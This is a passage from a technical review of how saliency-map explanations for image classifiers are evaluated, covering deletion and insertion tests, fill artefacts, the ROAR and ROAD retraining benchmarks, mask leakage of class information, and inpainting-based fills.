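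Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, reached a similar conclusion about unusual images with a simpler experiment. They ran both tests on 100 images with a ResNet-50 that identifies bird species, using Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. They then plotted the network's features for the altered images and for 500 unmodified test images in two dimensions. Images with 40% of their area blacked out already lay far from the unmodified ones. Blurred images also lay outside the main cluster, but not as far out, which supports using a blurred canvas. The plot is only rough evidence because reducing many features to two dimensions distorts distances.

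Gomez and colleagues suggest that the missing object may be part of the problem. Classifiers learn from photographs that contain a recognisable object, but both tests produce images without one. Even a perfectly smooth fill would not fix this.

Researchers disagree about which score to trust. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, prefer deletion because its early images stay close to the original, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary canvas (pure black in their tests). *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) uses insertion as the main score because adversarial effects can distort deletion scores. Both concerns are reasonable, but a flaw in one score does not show that the other is reliable.

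### Stable rankings can still be wrong

Picard and colleagues tested 11 fills on 14,000 saliency maps for a ResNet-50 and found that the fill changes the ranking of saliency methods much less on insertion than on deletion. The insertion ranking was less stable on a vision transformer, where they used nine fills and 6,000 maps. In theory, insertion should depend on the fill as much as deletion does, so the stability needs an explanation.

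Every fill seems to cause the network the same kind of difficulty at the start, and the maps that remove this difficulty in the fewest steps seem to score best. Compact maps probably have an advantage because they restore intact pieces of the photograph with little border. If so, the stable ranking partly reflects how compact the maps are.

As with deletion, the insertion score is V − E, where V is the area under the curve with true removal and E is the average drop that the canvas causes. In this made-up example, map A is better than map B (V = 0.60 versus 0.55), but it is more scattered and has a larger E.

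| Canvas | E for map A | E for map B | Score for map A | Score for map B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Grey | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Noise | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

Map B wins on all three canvases, although map A is the better map.

### Fine maps and coarse maps

Novello and colleagues found that deletion and insertion favour maps of different coarseness. Their saliency method divides an image into a grid and blacks out random sets of cells. It then uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) to score how strongly the classifier's output depends on whether each cell is visible. The score is zero if the two are independent. Smooth interpolation turns the grid of scores into a full-size map.

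They varied the grid size for MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, on 1,000 ImageNet images and averaged the scores over 27 runs. The table shows three of the grids.

| Grid | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 0.402 | 0.097 |
| 9×9 | 0.354 | 0.092 |
| 10×10 | 0.340 | 0.090 |

Going from 6×6 to 10×10 improved the deletion score by about 7% but worsened the insertion score by about 15%. The comparison of different methods shows a similar pattern. On EfficientNet, Integrated Gradients, which makes scattered pixel-level maps, had the best deletion score (0.078, against 0.113 for RISE) but did worse than RISE on insertion (0.248 against 0.439).

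Edges could cause this trade-off. A cell in the 10×10 grid is about 22 pixels wide, compared with 37 in the 6×6 grid, so separate cells would have about 1.7 times as much border for the same area. The interpolated regions are not square, but a finer map can still break into more, smaller pieces. On a black canvas, the extra border would lower the class probability in both tests, which would improve the deletion score and worsen the insertion score.

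Novello and colleagues argue instead that maps score better on deletion when they pinpoint the most important regions, whereas a more spread-out map does better on insertion because it restores useful secondary details. But Gomez and colleagues point out that both tests use only the order of the pixels. When they changed the contrast of a saliency map so that one version looked broad and another sharply focused, the scores stayed the same. Spread can therefore affect the scores only through the shape of the highest-ranked regions.

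A saliency map may have one clear peak and almost equal values everywhere else, but the tests still delete or restore the remaining pixels in strict order. Tiny differences, which may be noise, then decide where the new edges appear. Gomez and colleagues proposed additional measures that compare each change in the class score with the saliency value of the region responsible. On the insertion test, the correlation between the two was close to zero for nearly every method. However, these measures use the same altered images, with the same added edges.

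Work on optimised masks suggests that edges are not the only cause of the trade-off. Qi and colleagues developed I-GOS, which searches for a mask that lowers the class score, and evaluated it using a blurred fill in both tests. According to *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), I-GOS tends to find masks that "break" important features without covering all of them. Such masks do well on deletion but poorly on insertion, and the problem gets worse at higher resolution. A successor, iGOS++, raised insertion scores from 66% to 73% for 7×7 maps and from 59% to 72% for 28×28 and 224×224 maps. Because the fill was blurred, edges between the photograph and a constant colour cannot explain this pattern, though borders between sharp and blurred regions might contribute.

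The two tests could disagree even if deletion added no edges. Shanklin and colleagues compare conflicting measures, including one of whether the chosen features are enough to support a prediction and one of whether the prediction depends on them. In a photograph of several goldfish, restoring one fish may be enough for the right answer, but deleting one may leave the answer unchanged because the others are still visible.

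Novello and colleagues changed the grid but kept the canvas black, so their experiment cannot separate these explanations. Repeating it with several canvases and with pieces of a fixed size for every map would show how much of the trade-off depends on the border.

### Subtracting one score from the other

Edges push the insertion and deletion scores in opposite directions, so combining the scores might cancel the error. Blücher and colleagues call the difference between the scores for the two deletion orders the symmetric relevance gain. With the same fill throughout, it equals the insertion score minus the deletion score.

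A comparison of three saliency methods shows why a single deletion order is not enough. With patches from training images as the fill, Integrated Gradients ranked first in most-relevant-first deletion and last in least-relevant-first deletion. With fills from an image-generating model, these positions were reversed. The combined score gave consistent rankings across 40 combinations of fill, region shape, region count and network.

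Subtraction does remove one source of disagreement. If R is the area for random deletion, I the insertion score and D the deletion score, then

(I − R) + (R − D) = I − D.

A harsh fill lowers R, the score for random deletion. This leaves a map less room to beat random deletion when the most important pixels are deleted first, and more room when they are deleted last. The combined score adds the two margins, so R cancels.

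The errors should also partly cancel because the border runs along the same line in both images. After the same number of steps, the insertion image keeps exactly the pixels that the deletion image has lost. But the border may lower the probability by a different amount in each test. Suppose that, after 10% of the pixels have been deleted or inserted, true removal would give a probability of 0.8 in the deletion test and 0.2 in the insertion test. If the border lowers these to 0.5 and 0.05, the measured difference (insertion minus deletion) is −0.45 instead of −0.60. An error of 0.15 remains, partly because a probability of 0.2 has little room to fall. There is even less reason to expect the errors to match if insertion uses a blurred canvas and deletion uses zeros.

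*Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) uses the two orders to estimate how much of a drop in accuracy comes from artefacts rather than lost information.

Picard and colleagues tested the combined score on 12 saliency methods with 10 fills and found that the ranking still depended on the fill. They think the earlier study found more consistency because it didn't test fills that remove a lot of information. The size of the deleted pieces may matter too. Blücher and colleagues deleted whole regions, which gives every map pieces of the same shape and limits the amount of border. Wang and Wang found that the choice of fill matters less when a test deletes large patches.

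## Retraining the classifier, and what the shape of the deleted region reveals

A classifier may fail on images with blank patches because its training images had none. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", which trains a new classifier on images with the same kind of deletions.

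1. Train a network on the original images and make a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels (the top 10%, for example) with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network, from random starting weights, on the modified training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the modified test images.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels deleted.

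Low accuracy is a good result because it suggests that the map highlighted the pixels with the useful information. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 saliency methods with ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds). They also ran the reverse test, keep and retrain, which deletes everything except the top-ranked pixels. For the two tests together, they trained five networks on each of 540 modified datasets, or 2,700 networks in all.

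Retraining recovers most of the accuracy lost to random deletion. The original ImageNet network was 76.68% accurate on complete images but only 0.5% accurate after 90% of the pixels were deleted at random. Networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%, so about 63 of the 76 percentage points that the original network lost were due to unfamiliar images rather than missing information. The remaining 10% of a 224×224-pixel image is about 5,000 pixels, as many as in a 71×71 thumbnail, spread over the whole picture. Retraining accustoms the network to the fill's colour and smoothness as well as its edges, so the experiment does not show how much of the loss came from edges alone.

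The table gives the percentage accuracy on ImageNet after retraining. SmoothGrad-Squared makes gradient maps for 15 noisy copies of an image, then squares the maps and averages them. VarGrad takes the variance of the original maps instead.

| Order of deletion | 10% deleted | 50% deleted | 90% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.7 | 69.1 | 63.5 |
| Sobel edge detector | 72.9 | 71.6 | 65.9 |
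| Plain gradient | 72.9 | 71.0 | 66.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2 | 72.0 | 68.2 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 69.4 | 41.6 | 11.1 |
| VarGrad | 69.2 | 39.2 | 10.4 |

Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients did worse than random numbers at every level of deletion, although both had seemed to work without retraining. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random.

### A test of a different network

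Sarpong and Commey call ROAR "one of the more defensible faithfulness criteria" because it controls for unfamiliar images. But faithfulness concerns the network the map is meant to explain, and ROAR measures the accuracy of a newly trained one. Suppose the original network recognises dogs by their faces, and a map correctly highlights the face. A network trained on dogs without faces can learn to use ears and tails instead. Its accuracy then stays high, so the correct map gets a poor score.

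Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network differs from the original. They argue that if accuracy falls, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not fall, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels contained the same information.

An experiment with artificial data illustrates the benefit of retraining. Each example has 16 features, only four of which contain information about the class, and all 16 share a source of noise. A ranking that puts the 12 uninformative features first is meant to be the worst possible. Deleting features in this order without retraining quickly lowered a linear model's accuracy, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

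Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR, but the original model uses the uninformative features. It subtracts them from the four informative features to cancel the shared noise, and deleting them disrupts that cancellation. A retrained model can cancel the noise with those four alone. ROAR therefore correctly identifies which features contain information about the class, while the ordinary deletion test comes closer to identifying which features the original model used.

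### How a network can read the mask

Retraining also creates a new problem, because the shape of the deleted region may reveal the class. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) had already found a similar problem in saliency methods that train a pixel selector and a classifier together. The selector can encode the prediction in its choice of pixels. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, which introduced the ROAD benchmark, Yao Rong, Tobias Leemann and colleagues showed that retraining tests have the same weakness.

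They give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good saliency map highlights the object, so ROAR deletes it and leaves a hole on the same side. A new network can learn to classify every image correctly from the position of the hole. Accuracy then does not fall, so ROAR gives a good map the worst possible score.

Rong and colleagues use mutual information, written I(A; B), to separate this effect from the information in the remaining pixels. Mutual information measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. One bit is enough to decide between two equally likely classes. Mutual information also limits accuracy. If an image contains half a bit about two equally common classes, the best possible classifier is between 75 and 89% accurate. The accuracy of a retrained classifier can therefore serve as a rough measure of the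 information left in an image.

Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after deletion and filling. The information that x′ and M together contain about C is the same whichever of them comes first:

I(C; M) + I(C; x′ | M) = I(C; x′) + I(C; M | x′).

The vertical bar means "once this is known". Rearranging gives Rong and colleagues' formula:

I(C; x′) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

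The left side is what ROAR measures, the class information in the altered image. The terms on the right are:

- feature information, which the image adds for someone who already knows the mask
- mask information, which the mask contains by itself
- the mitigator, which is whatever the mask would still add for someone who has seen the image

In the left-or-right example, the mask determines the class, so the feature information is 0 and the mask information is 1 bit. If the hole is visible, the mask adds nothing to what the image already shows, so the mitigator is 0 and the result is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If the fill hides the hole completely, the image contains no information about the class, but knowing the mask would add a full bit. The mitigator is therefore 1, and the result is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, the correct score for a map that found the whole object.

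A constant fill keeps the mitigator close to 0 because the jumps in pixel value at the boundary outline the hole, and the identical values inside it show which pixels are missing. Retraining teaches the network not to treat these edges as part of a maze, but it also lets the network use them to predict the class.

The extra evidence from the shape of the deleted region lowers a map's score when the most relevant pixels are deleted first and raises it when they are deleted last. Rong and colleagues describe a map that ranks pixels so that deletion starts at the top of the image for one class and at the bottom for the other. A retrained network could identify the class from the position of the hole, so the map would get a perfect score in least-relevant-first deletion without containing any information about which pixels matter.

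### Classifying images from masks alone

Rong and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to measure how much information masks carry about an image's class. They made masks from eight kinds of saliency map, four based on Integrated Gradients and four on a gradient method called Guided Backprop. They trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, without the images' pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on complete images.

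A mask that follows the edges of a ship is a rough drawing of a ship, so a faithful map can easily reveal the class. The mask may also reveal the original network's prediction, because researchers usually make a saliency map for the predicted class. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) found similar leaks in small artificial datasets built from logical rules. Several methods rarely put information into the mask when the rules were simple, but masks consistently contained it when the rules were more complex.

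Rong and colleagues checked that the mask could be recovered from a filled image by training a small network to label each pixel as original or filled. It made almost no errors when the fill was the mean colour. The mitigator was therefore close to zero, and a retrained classifier had access to nearly all the mask information.

This may help to explain why Integrated Gradients did worse than random in Hooker and colleagues' experiment. The retrained network was 68.2% accurate when the researchers deleted the top 90% of pixels, and 70.4% accurate when they kept only the top 10%. Both figures are higher than the figure of about 63.5% for a random 10% of pixels, although the two tests kept opposite ends of the same ranking. A mask that reveals the class would raise accuracy in both tests.

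### ROAD: a fill that hides the mask

Rong and colleagues' remedy is to replace the constant fill with values that blend into the surroundings. They call the fill noisy linear imputation.

1. Treat every deleted pixel as an unknown value.
2. For each one, write an equation that sets it equal to a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each, so the weights add up to 1.
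3. Put in the known values of the kept pixels. Deleted neighbours stay as unknowns, which links the equations together.
4. Solve all the equations at once.
5. Add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the solution, so that a network cannot learn to spot exact averages.

Suppose a single deleted pixel has direct neighbours of 100, 102, 104 and 106 and diagonal neighbours of 98, 102, 104 and 108. Each group adds up to 412, so the new value is 412/6 + 412/12 = 103. Before noise is added, the steps to the direct neighbours are only 1 or 3. A fill of 124 would create steps of 18 to 24, and a fill of 0 would create steps of at least 100.

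In a larger hole, every filled value is still an average of its neighbours, so none can be brighter than the brightest kept pixel around the hole or darker than the darkest. A hole in a snowfield therefore can't be filled with black. But averaging does not restore texture, so a large hole in fur becomes a smooth patch with a little noise, and its outline may remain visible.

The fill makes the mask much harder to detect. The network used to find filled pixels made far more errors with it than with the mean colour. An image-generating network hid the mask even better, but it sometimes added new patterns, and Rong and colleagues preferred the simpler fill.

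The next table shows the effect on CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) for one of the maps based on Integrated Gradients. The test deleted the most relevant pixels first, and accuracy on complete images was 84.5%.

| Fill | Retrained? | 10% deleted | 50% deleted | 90% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | No | 44.1 | 14.7 | 10.9 |
| Mean colour | Yes | 74.9 | 75.0 | 65.2 |
| Noisy linear | No | 67.7 | 45.6 | 24.6 |
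| Noisy linear | Yes | 69.7 | 67.5 | 60.4 |

Filling the deleted pixels with the mean colour was much more damaging than the noisy linear fill for the original network, but less damaging for a retrained one. The likely reason is that the mean colour leaves the mask visible. The noisy linear fill depends only on the kept pixels and random noise, so a network that can detect the mask could in principle compute the same averages. An image filled with the mean colour therefore contains at least as much information as one with the noisy linear fill, including the exact shape of the hole.

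Rong and colleagues then compared how different versions of the test rank the eight maps. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They repeated the comparison with a ResNet-50 on Food-101.

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, mean colour | CIFAR-10, noisy linear | Food-101, mean colour | Food-101, noisy linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both deletion orders, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
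| Both deletion orders, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With the noisy linear fill, retraining changed the rankings so little that Rong and colleagues left it out. ROAD, short for "remove and debias", is therefore an ordinary deletion test that uses this fill. Testing one saliency method on CIFAR-10 took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

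The two deletion orders agree less reliably. On CIFAR-10 their agreement improved greatly, but on Food-101 it fell from 0.32 to −0.03 without retraining, which is how researchers normally use ROAD. Rong and colleagues note that the Food-101 curves are often very close, so small differences can change the ranking. They also doubt that perfect agreement is desirable, because one map might be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels and another at finding relevant ones.

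Some later papers overstate what ROAD achieves. *H-Sets* (2026) reasonably chose it because insertion and deletion add artefacts and ROAR takes a lot of computation. But it reports only most-relevant-first results, on the ground that both orders give the same results, and the Food-101 figures contradict this. Trędowicz and colleagues write that ROAD's fill removes both the unfamiliarity of masked images and the leak of class information, but the CIFAR-10 accuracies do not support this for heavy deletion. With half the pixels filled in, the original network was 45.6% accurate and a retrained one 67.5%, so the images were still unfamiliar to the original network.

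*Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) describes ROAD more cautiously, as a way to reduce some artefacts of deletion but not every difference from normal images. In its tests on satellite images of burn scars, the two deletion orders gave the same ranking of all nine saliency methods. Agreement between the orders therefore seems to vary a great deal between datasets.

ROAR and ROAD can also fail to separate good maps from bad ones when many pixels contain the same information. Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, tested this with artificial data in which each of 64 features differed between two classes. One such feature is enough to classify roughly 97% of the examples correctly. They mixed more and more noise into a correct map, but the scores from both tests hardly changed, because a retrained network can do well with very few intact features.

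Park and colleagues propose subtracting the saliency map from the image instead of deleting pixels, then using an image-generating model to make the result look natural. When they left out the second step, every saliency method scored worse than random. They concluded that the new network had learned to recognise traces of the subtracted map. Class information can therefore leak even when no pixels are deleted. They accept that deleting pixels is reasonable when the aim is only to rank individual pixels.

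### Positive and negative scores

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, offer a different reason why ROAR ranks Integrated Gradients below random. Integrated Gradients gives positive scores to pixels that support the predicted class and negative scores to pixels that count against it. ROAR deletes the pixels with the highest scores first, so it deletes those with large negative scores last, although they may be highly informative.

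Suppose a vertical stroke appears in both 1s and 7s, and counts as evidence for a 1 and against a 7. ROAR deletes the stroke from the 1s but leaves it in the 7s. In the modified dataset, the stroke appears only in 7s, so a new network can use it to identify them, even though it was evidence against a 7 before the deletion.

Cai and colleagues suggest testing which pixels are worth keeping. The table gives the retrained classifier's accuracy, as a percentage, with only 10% of the pixels left. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and STL-10 contains photographs from ten classes.

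| Dataset | Random pixels | Integrated Gradients, lowest scores kept | Integrated Gradients, highest scores kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78.6 | 97.0 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.3 | 79.5 | 83.9 |
| STL-10 | 60.2 | 60.7 | 72.0 |

Keeping the highest-scoring pixels gave better accuracy than keeping the lowest-scoring ones on all three datasets, as expected from an informative map. However, a visible mask can also raise accuracy in both tests. Cai and colleagues filled deleted pixels with the reference value that Integrated Gradients uses, so a network could probably still detect the mask. Their results do not show how much of the accuracy came from the remaining pixels and how much from the shape they formed.

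Hooker and colleagues' results give some support to the argument about negative scores. When they squared the scores, so that large negative values ranked as high as large positive ones, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop all went from worse than random to slightly better than random. But squaring alone performed far worse than SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

Cai and colleagues also propose retraining only the network's final layer, which turns its features into class scores. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. The retrained network also stays closer to the original because the earlier layers do not change, but the edge filters in those layers still respond to every boundary step. When Cai and colleagues kept the top 10% of pixels on CIFAR-10, accuracy for Integrated Gradients was 31.6% with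 this method and 83.9% with full retraining. Integrated Gradients still ranked above random pixels, which scored 19.1%.

### Blurring a map can improve its score

Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to delete whole objects, while the less successful methods deleted pixels scattered over the image. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, argue that ROAR rewards maps that delete such compact regions, even if the maps contain no information about the network.

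One experiment compared two kinds of random deletion on CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs. One kind deleted scattered pixels, and the other deleted a single rectangle of the same total area. With half of each image deleted, the retrained classifier's accuracy was 71% for scattered pixels and 28% for the rectangle. With 90% deleted, the figures were 62% and 5%. The network had no influence on which pixels were deleted, so the whole difference came from their layout.

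Wang and Wang found the opposite without retraining: deleting small patches lowered the predicted probability faster than deleting large ones of the same total area. The two results are compatible because a network that hasn't been trained on images with deleted pixels is probably affected most by the many edges around scattered deletions. Once retraining has made it less sensitive to those edges, it can use neighbouring pixels to make up for the missing ones, which is much harder with a large hole. A compact map may therefore be at a disadvantage in the deletion test but at an advantage in ROAR.

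To see whether this affects real saliency maps, Song and colleagues applied two filters separately to each map. A Gaussian filter blurs the map, and max-pooling replaces each value with the highest value nearby. Both turn isolated peaks into larger patches. They tested nine maps at three deletion levels on CIFAR-10, CUB-200 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), for 81 comparisons per filter. The table shows how often filtering improved the score.

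| Test | Gaussian filter | Max-pooling |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

The filters use only the finished map, so they cannot add information about the network to it. This follows from the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Song and colleagues conclude that a better ROAR score does not prove that a map contains more information about the network's decisions.

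They also give an example in which the score improves while all such information disappears. An image has two pixels, each randomly 0 or 1, and the class is the value of the first pixel. Which pixel the map ranks highest depends on the network it explains. ROAR deletes the highest-ranked pixel, so for some networks the first pixel remains and still reveals the class. If a filter changes every map so that the first pixel always ranks highest, ROAR always deletes the class information and the score improves, even though the map is now the same for every network.

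This argument does not prove that blurring makes real maps less faithful. If gradient maps contain random speckle, blurring could make their ranking more accurate without adding information, just as averaging several noisy measurements usually gives a better estimate than any single one. The experiment with random rectangles is harder to explain this way, because there was no real signal to recover.

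The keep-and-retrain results also suggest that compactness helped the methods that did best on ROAR. On ImageNet, retraining with only the top 10% of pixels from SmoothGrad-Squared gave 63.3% accuracy, about the same as keeping a random 10% (63.6%), and VarGrad gave only 53.4%. Deleting a compact region, as ROAR does, leaves a large hole in the image, but keeping only that region shows the classifier just part of the scene.

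Song and colleagues measured how scattered each map was by its total variation, the quantity that Dabkowski and Gal penalised in their masks. Saliency methods whose maps had lower total variation tended to have lower retrained accuracy, and so better ROAR scores. A linear fit explained 82 to 95% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels deleted. Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, did not clearly benefit from either filter.

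They advise researchers to report total variation alongside ROAR scores and not to rank methods by ROAR alone. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) shows why this would be useful. Using the method's maps to delete half the pixels in CIFAR-10 images reduced retrained accuracy to about 30%, well below the figures for competing methods. The paper presents this as proof that its method identifies the important features most accurately, but compact maps could produce the same result.

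## Blur, noise, inpainting and fills fitted to the model

Unlike retraining, changing the fill leaves the classifier unchanged. An ideal fill would show no border, keep none of the deleted content and add nothing new. Constant colours hide most of the content but add edges and flat patches. Researchers have tried to do better with blur, noise, image-generating models and pictures computed to produce no response in a particular classifier.

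### Blur and noise

Blur shrinks the boundary step in a deletion test, as it does on an insertion canvas, but much of the photograph survives. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, measured this on 1,000 photographs of birds. They filled the outline of each bird in four ways and ran the results through the network Inception-v3. The last column compares the filled photographs with the originals, where 1 means identical.

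| Fill inside the bird's outline | Still classified correctly (%) | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 92.3 | 1.000 |
| Blur | 26.4 | 0.941 |
| Grey | 13.3 | 0.731 |
| Inpainting | 8.9 | 0.707 |
| Noise | 4.4 | 0.692 |

Blurring the birds left twice as many photographs recognisable as painting them grey did. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 entire photographs, a ResNet-50 still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32. A deletion curve that uses blur as the fill can therefore end far above zero, however good the map is.

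LIME usually fills each segment with that segment's average colour, which has a similar weakness. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found that this fill hides less from a classifier than using one colour for all segments, whichever colour is chosen. The problem grows as the segments shrink, because the filled image becomes a mosaic of the original.

Agarwal and Nguyen treat lower accuracy as a sign of more thorough removal, and conclude that inpainting removes more than blur or grey. By that reasoning, noise would be the best fill. But true removal of the object would probably not bring accuracy to zero, because background such as a pond or a bird feeder is also evidence of the class. Accuracy can also fall because the fill itself disrupts classification, and the table can't separate this effect from removal.

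Noise avoids the flat patch that a constant colour leaves, but it puts edges inside the hole as well as around it. Suppose each deleted pixel gets an independent random value with mean b and variance s². The average squared step at the border is then

σ² + (μ − b)² + s²,

and the average squared difference between two neighbouring deleted pixels is 2s², where a constant fill would give 0. Uniform noise between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12. With PyTorch's figures for the red channel, the typical step at the border is about 94 levels out of 255, compared with 58 for the mean colour. Inside the hole, neighbouring pixels typically differ by about 104 levels. This may be why Jain and colleagues found almost the same missingness bias with random pixels as with black ones.

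In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) found that masks optimised with blur had small stray patches, while those optimised with noise had odd lines away from the object. They suspect that simple fills trigger false responses in the edge filters of a network's early layers.

### The average over plausible contents

Their alternative starts from what could have been in the hole. Let x_K be the kept pixels and z one possible set of values for the deleted ones. The ideal output is

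v(K) = Σ p(z | x_K) f(x_K, z),

where the sum runs over all possible contents and p(z | x_K) is how likely each one is, given the kept pixels. If f is the probability of a class given a complete image, this average is the probability of the class given the kept pixels alone. It follows from the ordinary rule for adding up probabilities over cases, and it gives a definite meaning to true removal.

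An inpainting model, or inpainter, fills a hole with content that fits the rest of the picture. It usually supplies only one fill, z, but the correct value is the classifier's average output over all plausible fills. Suppose the hole is on a kitchen counter where 30% of the plausible fills include a toaster. The classifier gives "toaster" a probability of 0.9 if there is one and 0.1 if there isn't. The correct value is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, but a single fill gives either 0.9 or 0.1.

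Drawing more samples reduces the standard error slowly. In this example, it is 0.37 for one sample, 0.12 for ten and 0.04 for a hundred. As Blücher and colleagues point out, the computation grows in proportion to the number of samples, and a deletion test would repeat it at every step.

Averaging a benchmark over thousands of photographs also cancels some of the error if the inpainter samples fills at random with the right probabilities, but many inpainters don't. If one always paints a bare counter, it gives 0.1 for every kitchen, so the average stays at 0.1 instead of approaching 0.34, however many kitchens are included.

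Classifying an average of the pictures is also no substitute for averaging the classifier's outputs. An equal blend of the toaster and the counter shows a faint toaster, and the classifier's output for it may be far from 0.34. Chang and colleagues used such a blend for one of their generative models, a variational autoencoder, because its average prediction worked better than its samples. ROAD's fill, an average of neighbouring pixels with some noise, also produces a single picture rather than an average of outputs.

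### What inpainting improved

Even a single inpainted sample can be much better than a grey patch. Agarwal and Nguyen compared LIME with grey fills to a version that uses an inpainter called DeepFill. They collected 100,000 altered images from each version, 500 for each of 200 photographs. With grey fills, about 20.5% of ResNet-50's top predictions fell into three classes (jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood, a mushroom). With inpainting, the predictions were spread almost evenly over the classes. This is strong evidence that inpainting removes the mask patterns that ResNet-50 misclassifies as objects.

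They also slid a 53×53 patch over 1,000 photographs and looked at positions outside the object's bounding box. A grey patch changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, and an inpainted one by 0.04. The true effect may not be zero, because the background can matter, but the grey patch's effect was more than twice the inpainted patch's.

Maps made with inpainting also improved on the ordinary deletion test, from 0.200 to 0.177 for occlusion and from 0.136 to 0.117 for LIME. The test still set deleted pixels to zero, so these maps had no advantage from a matching fill, but they could have differed in how much border they created.

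Chang and colleagues hid random pixels in 1,000 photographs, which should do little harm because the neighbouring pixels remain. The correct class kept a higher probability when the two generative models filled the holes than when blur, noise or the mean colour did. They then ran a deletion test on 1,533 photographs, filling the holes with a generative adversarial network (GAN), and counted how many pixels they had to delete, following each map, to lower the class score by a given amount.

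Their own maps, made with the same GAN, needed the fewest. They acknowledge that using the same GAN may have helped, but this doesn't explain the whole advantage, because their maps made with the autoencoder or with simple local averages also beat those made with blur or noise.

The results depend on whether the test preserves a region or deletes one. Chang and colleagues searched for a small region that was enough to preserve the prediction, because searching for a region to delete produced more artefacts. A deletion search can succeed by adding evidence for any wrong class. But when only a small region is preserved, the inpainter has to generate the whole background around an object. Agarwal and Nguyen tried this with DeepFill on 50 bird photographs and found feathers and beaks in the generated backgrounds. The results looked realistic when DeepFill replaced the bird instead, with the real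 background as context.

An insertion test with such an inpainter would have the problem of pasted feathers from its first steps, when only a few pixels of the bird are in place. A deletion test has the opposite problem, because its early holes are easy to fill and sometimes too easy.

### When the inpainter restores the evidence

*Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) replaced DeepFill with LaMa, a newer inpainter. LaMa is much faster than diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise in many steps. In one photograph, the researchers hid a segment containing three rose hips. The segment's outline missed a few pixels at the edge of the fruit, and LaMa used them to paint the rose hips back in. The fill removed almost all of the step at the segment's boundary, but the image still showed rose hips.

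Their remedy is to widen the hole. With a margin of eight pixels, LaMa painted background instead and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply. A margin works for compact regions, although it also deletes pixels that the saliency map did not select. Widening a 56×56 block by three pixels on each side deletes 23% more pixels. But if a map selects every fourth pixel in every fourth row, a margin of only two pixels deletes almost the whole photograph.

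Lindl and colleagues also measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the mean and covariance of a network's features for real and altered photographs. A lower distance indicates more realistic images. LaMa scored 6.7, LIME's plain segment colours 30.5 and DeepFill 56.5, so inpainting is not always more realistic than a flat colour. A low distance doesn't prove that a deletion is good, because a fill that restored every photograph perfectly would also score extremely well.

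The effect on LIME's maps was modest. Lindl and colleagues used Dabkowski and Gal's cropping test, which takes the logarithm of the crop's share of the image and subtracts the logarithm of the class probability for the crop, so lower scores are better. On 100 photographs, plain LIME averaged −1.63. The version with LaMa averaged −1.82 with a three-pixel margin and −1.69 with an eight-pixel margin, so the margin that removed the rose hips did not give the best average score.

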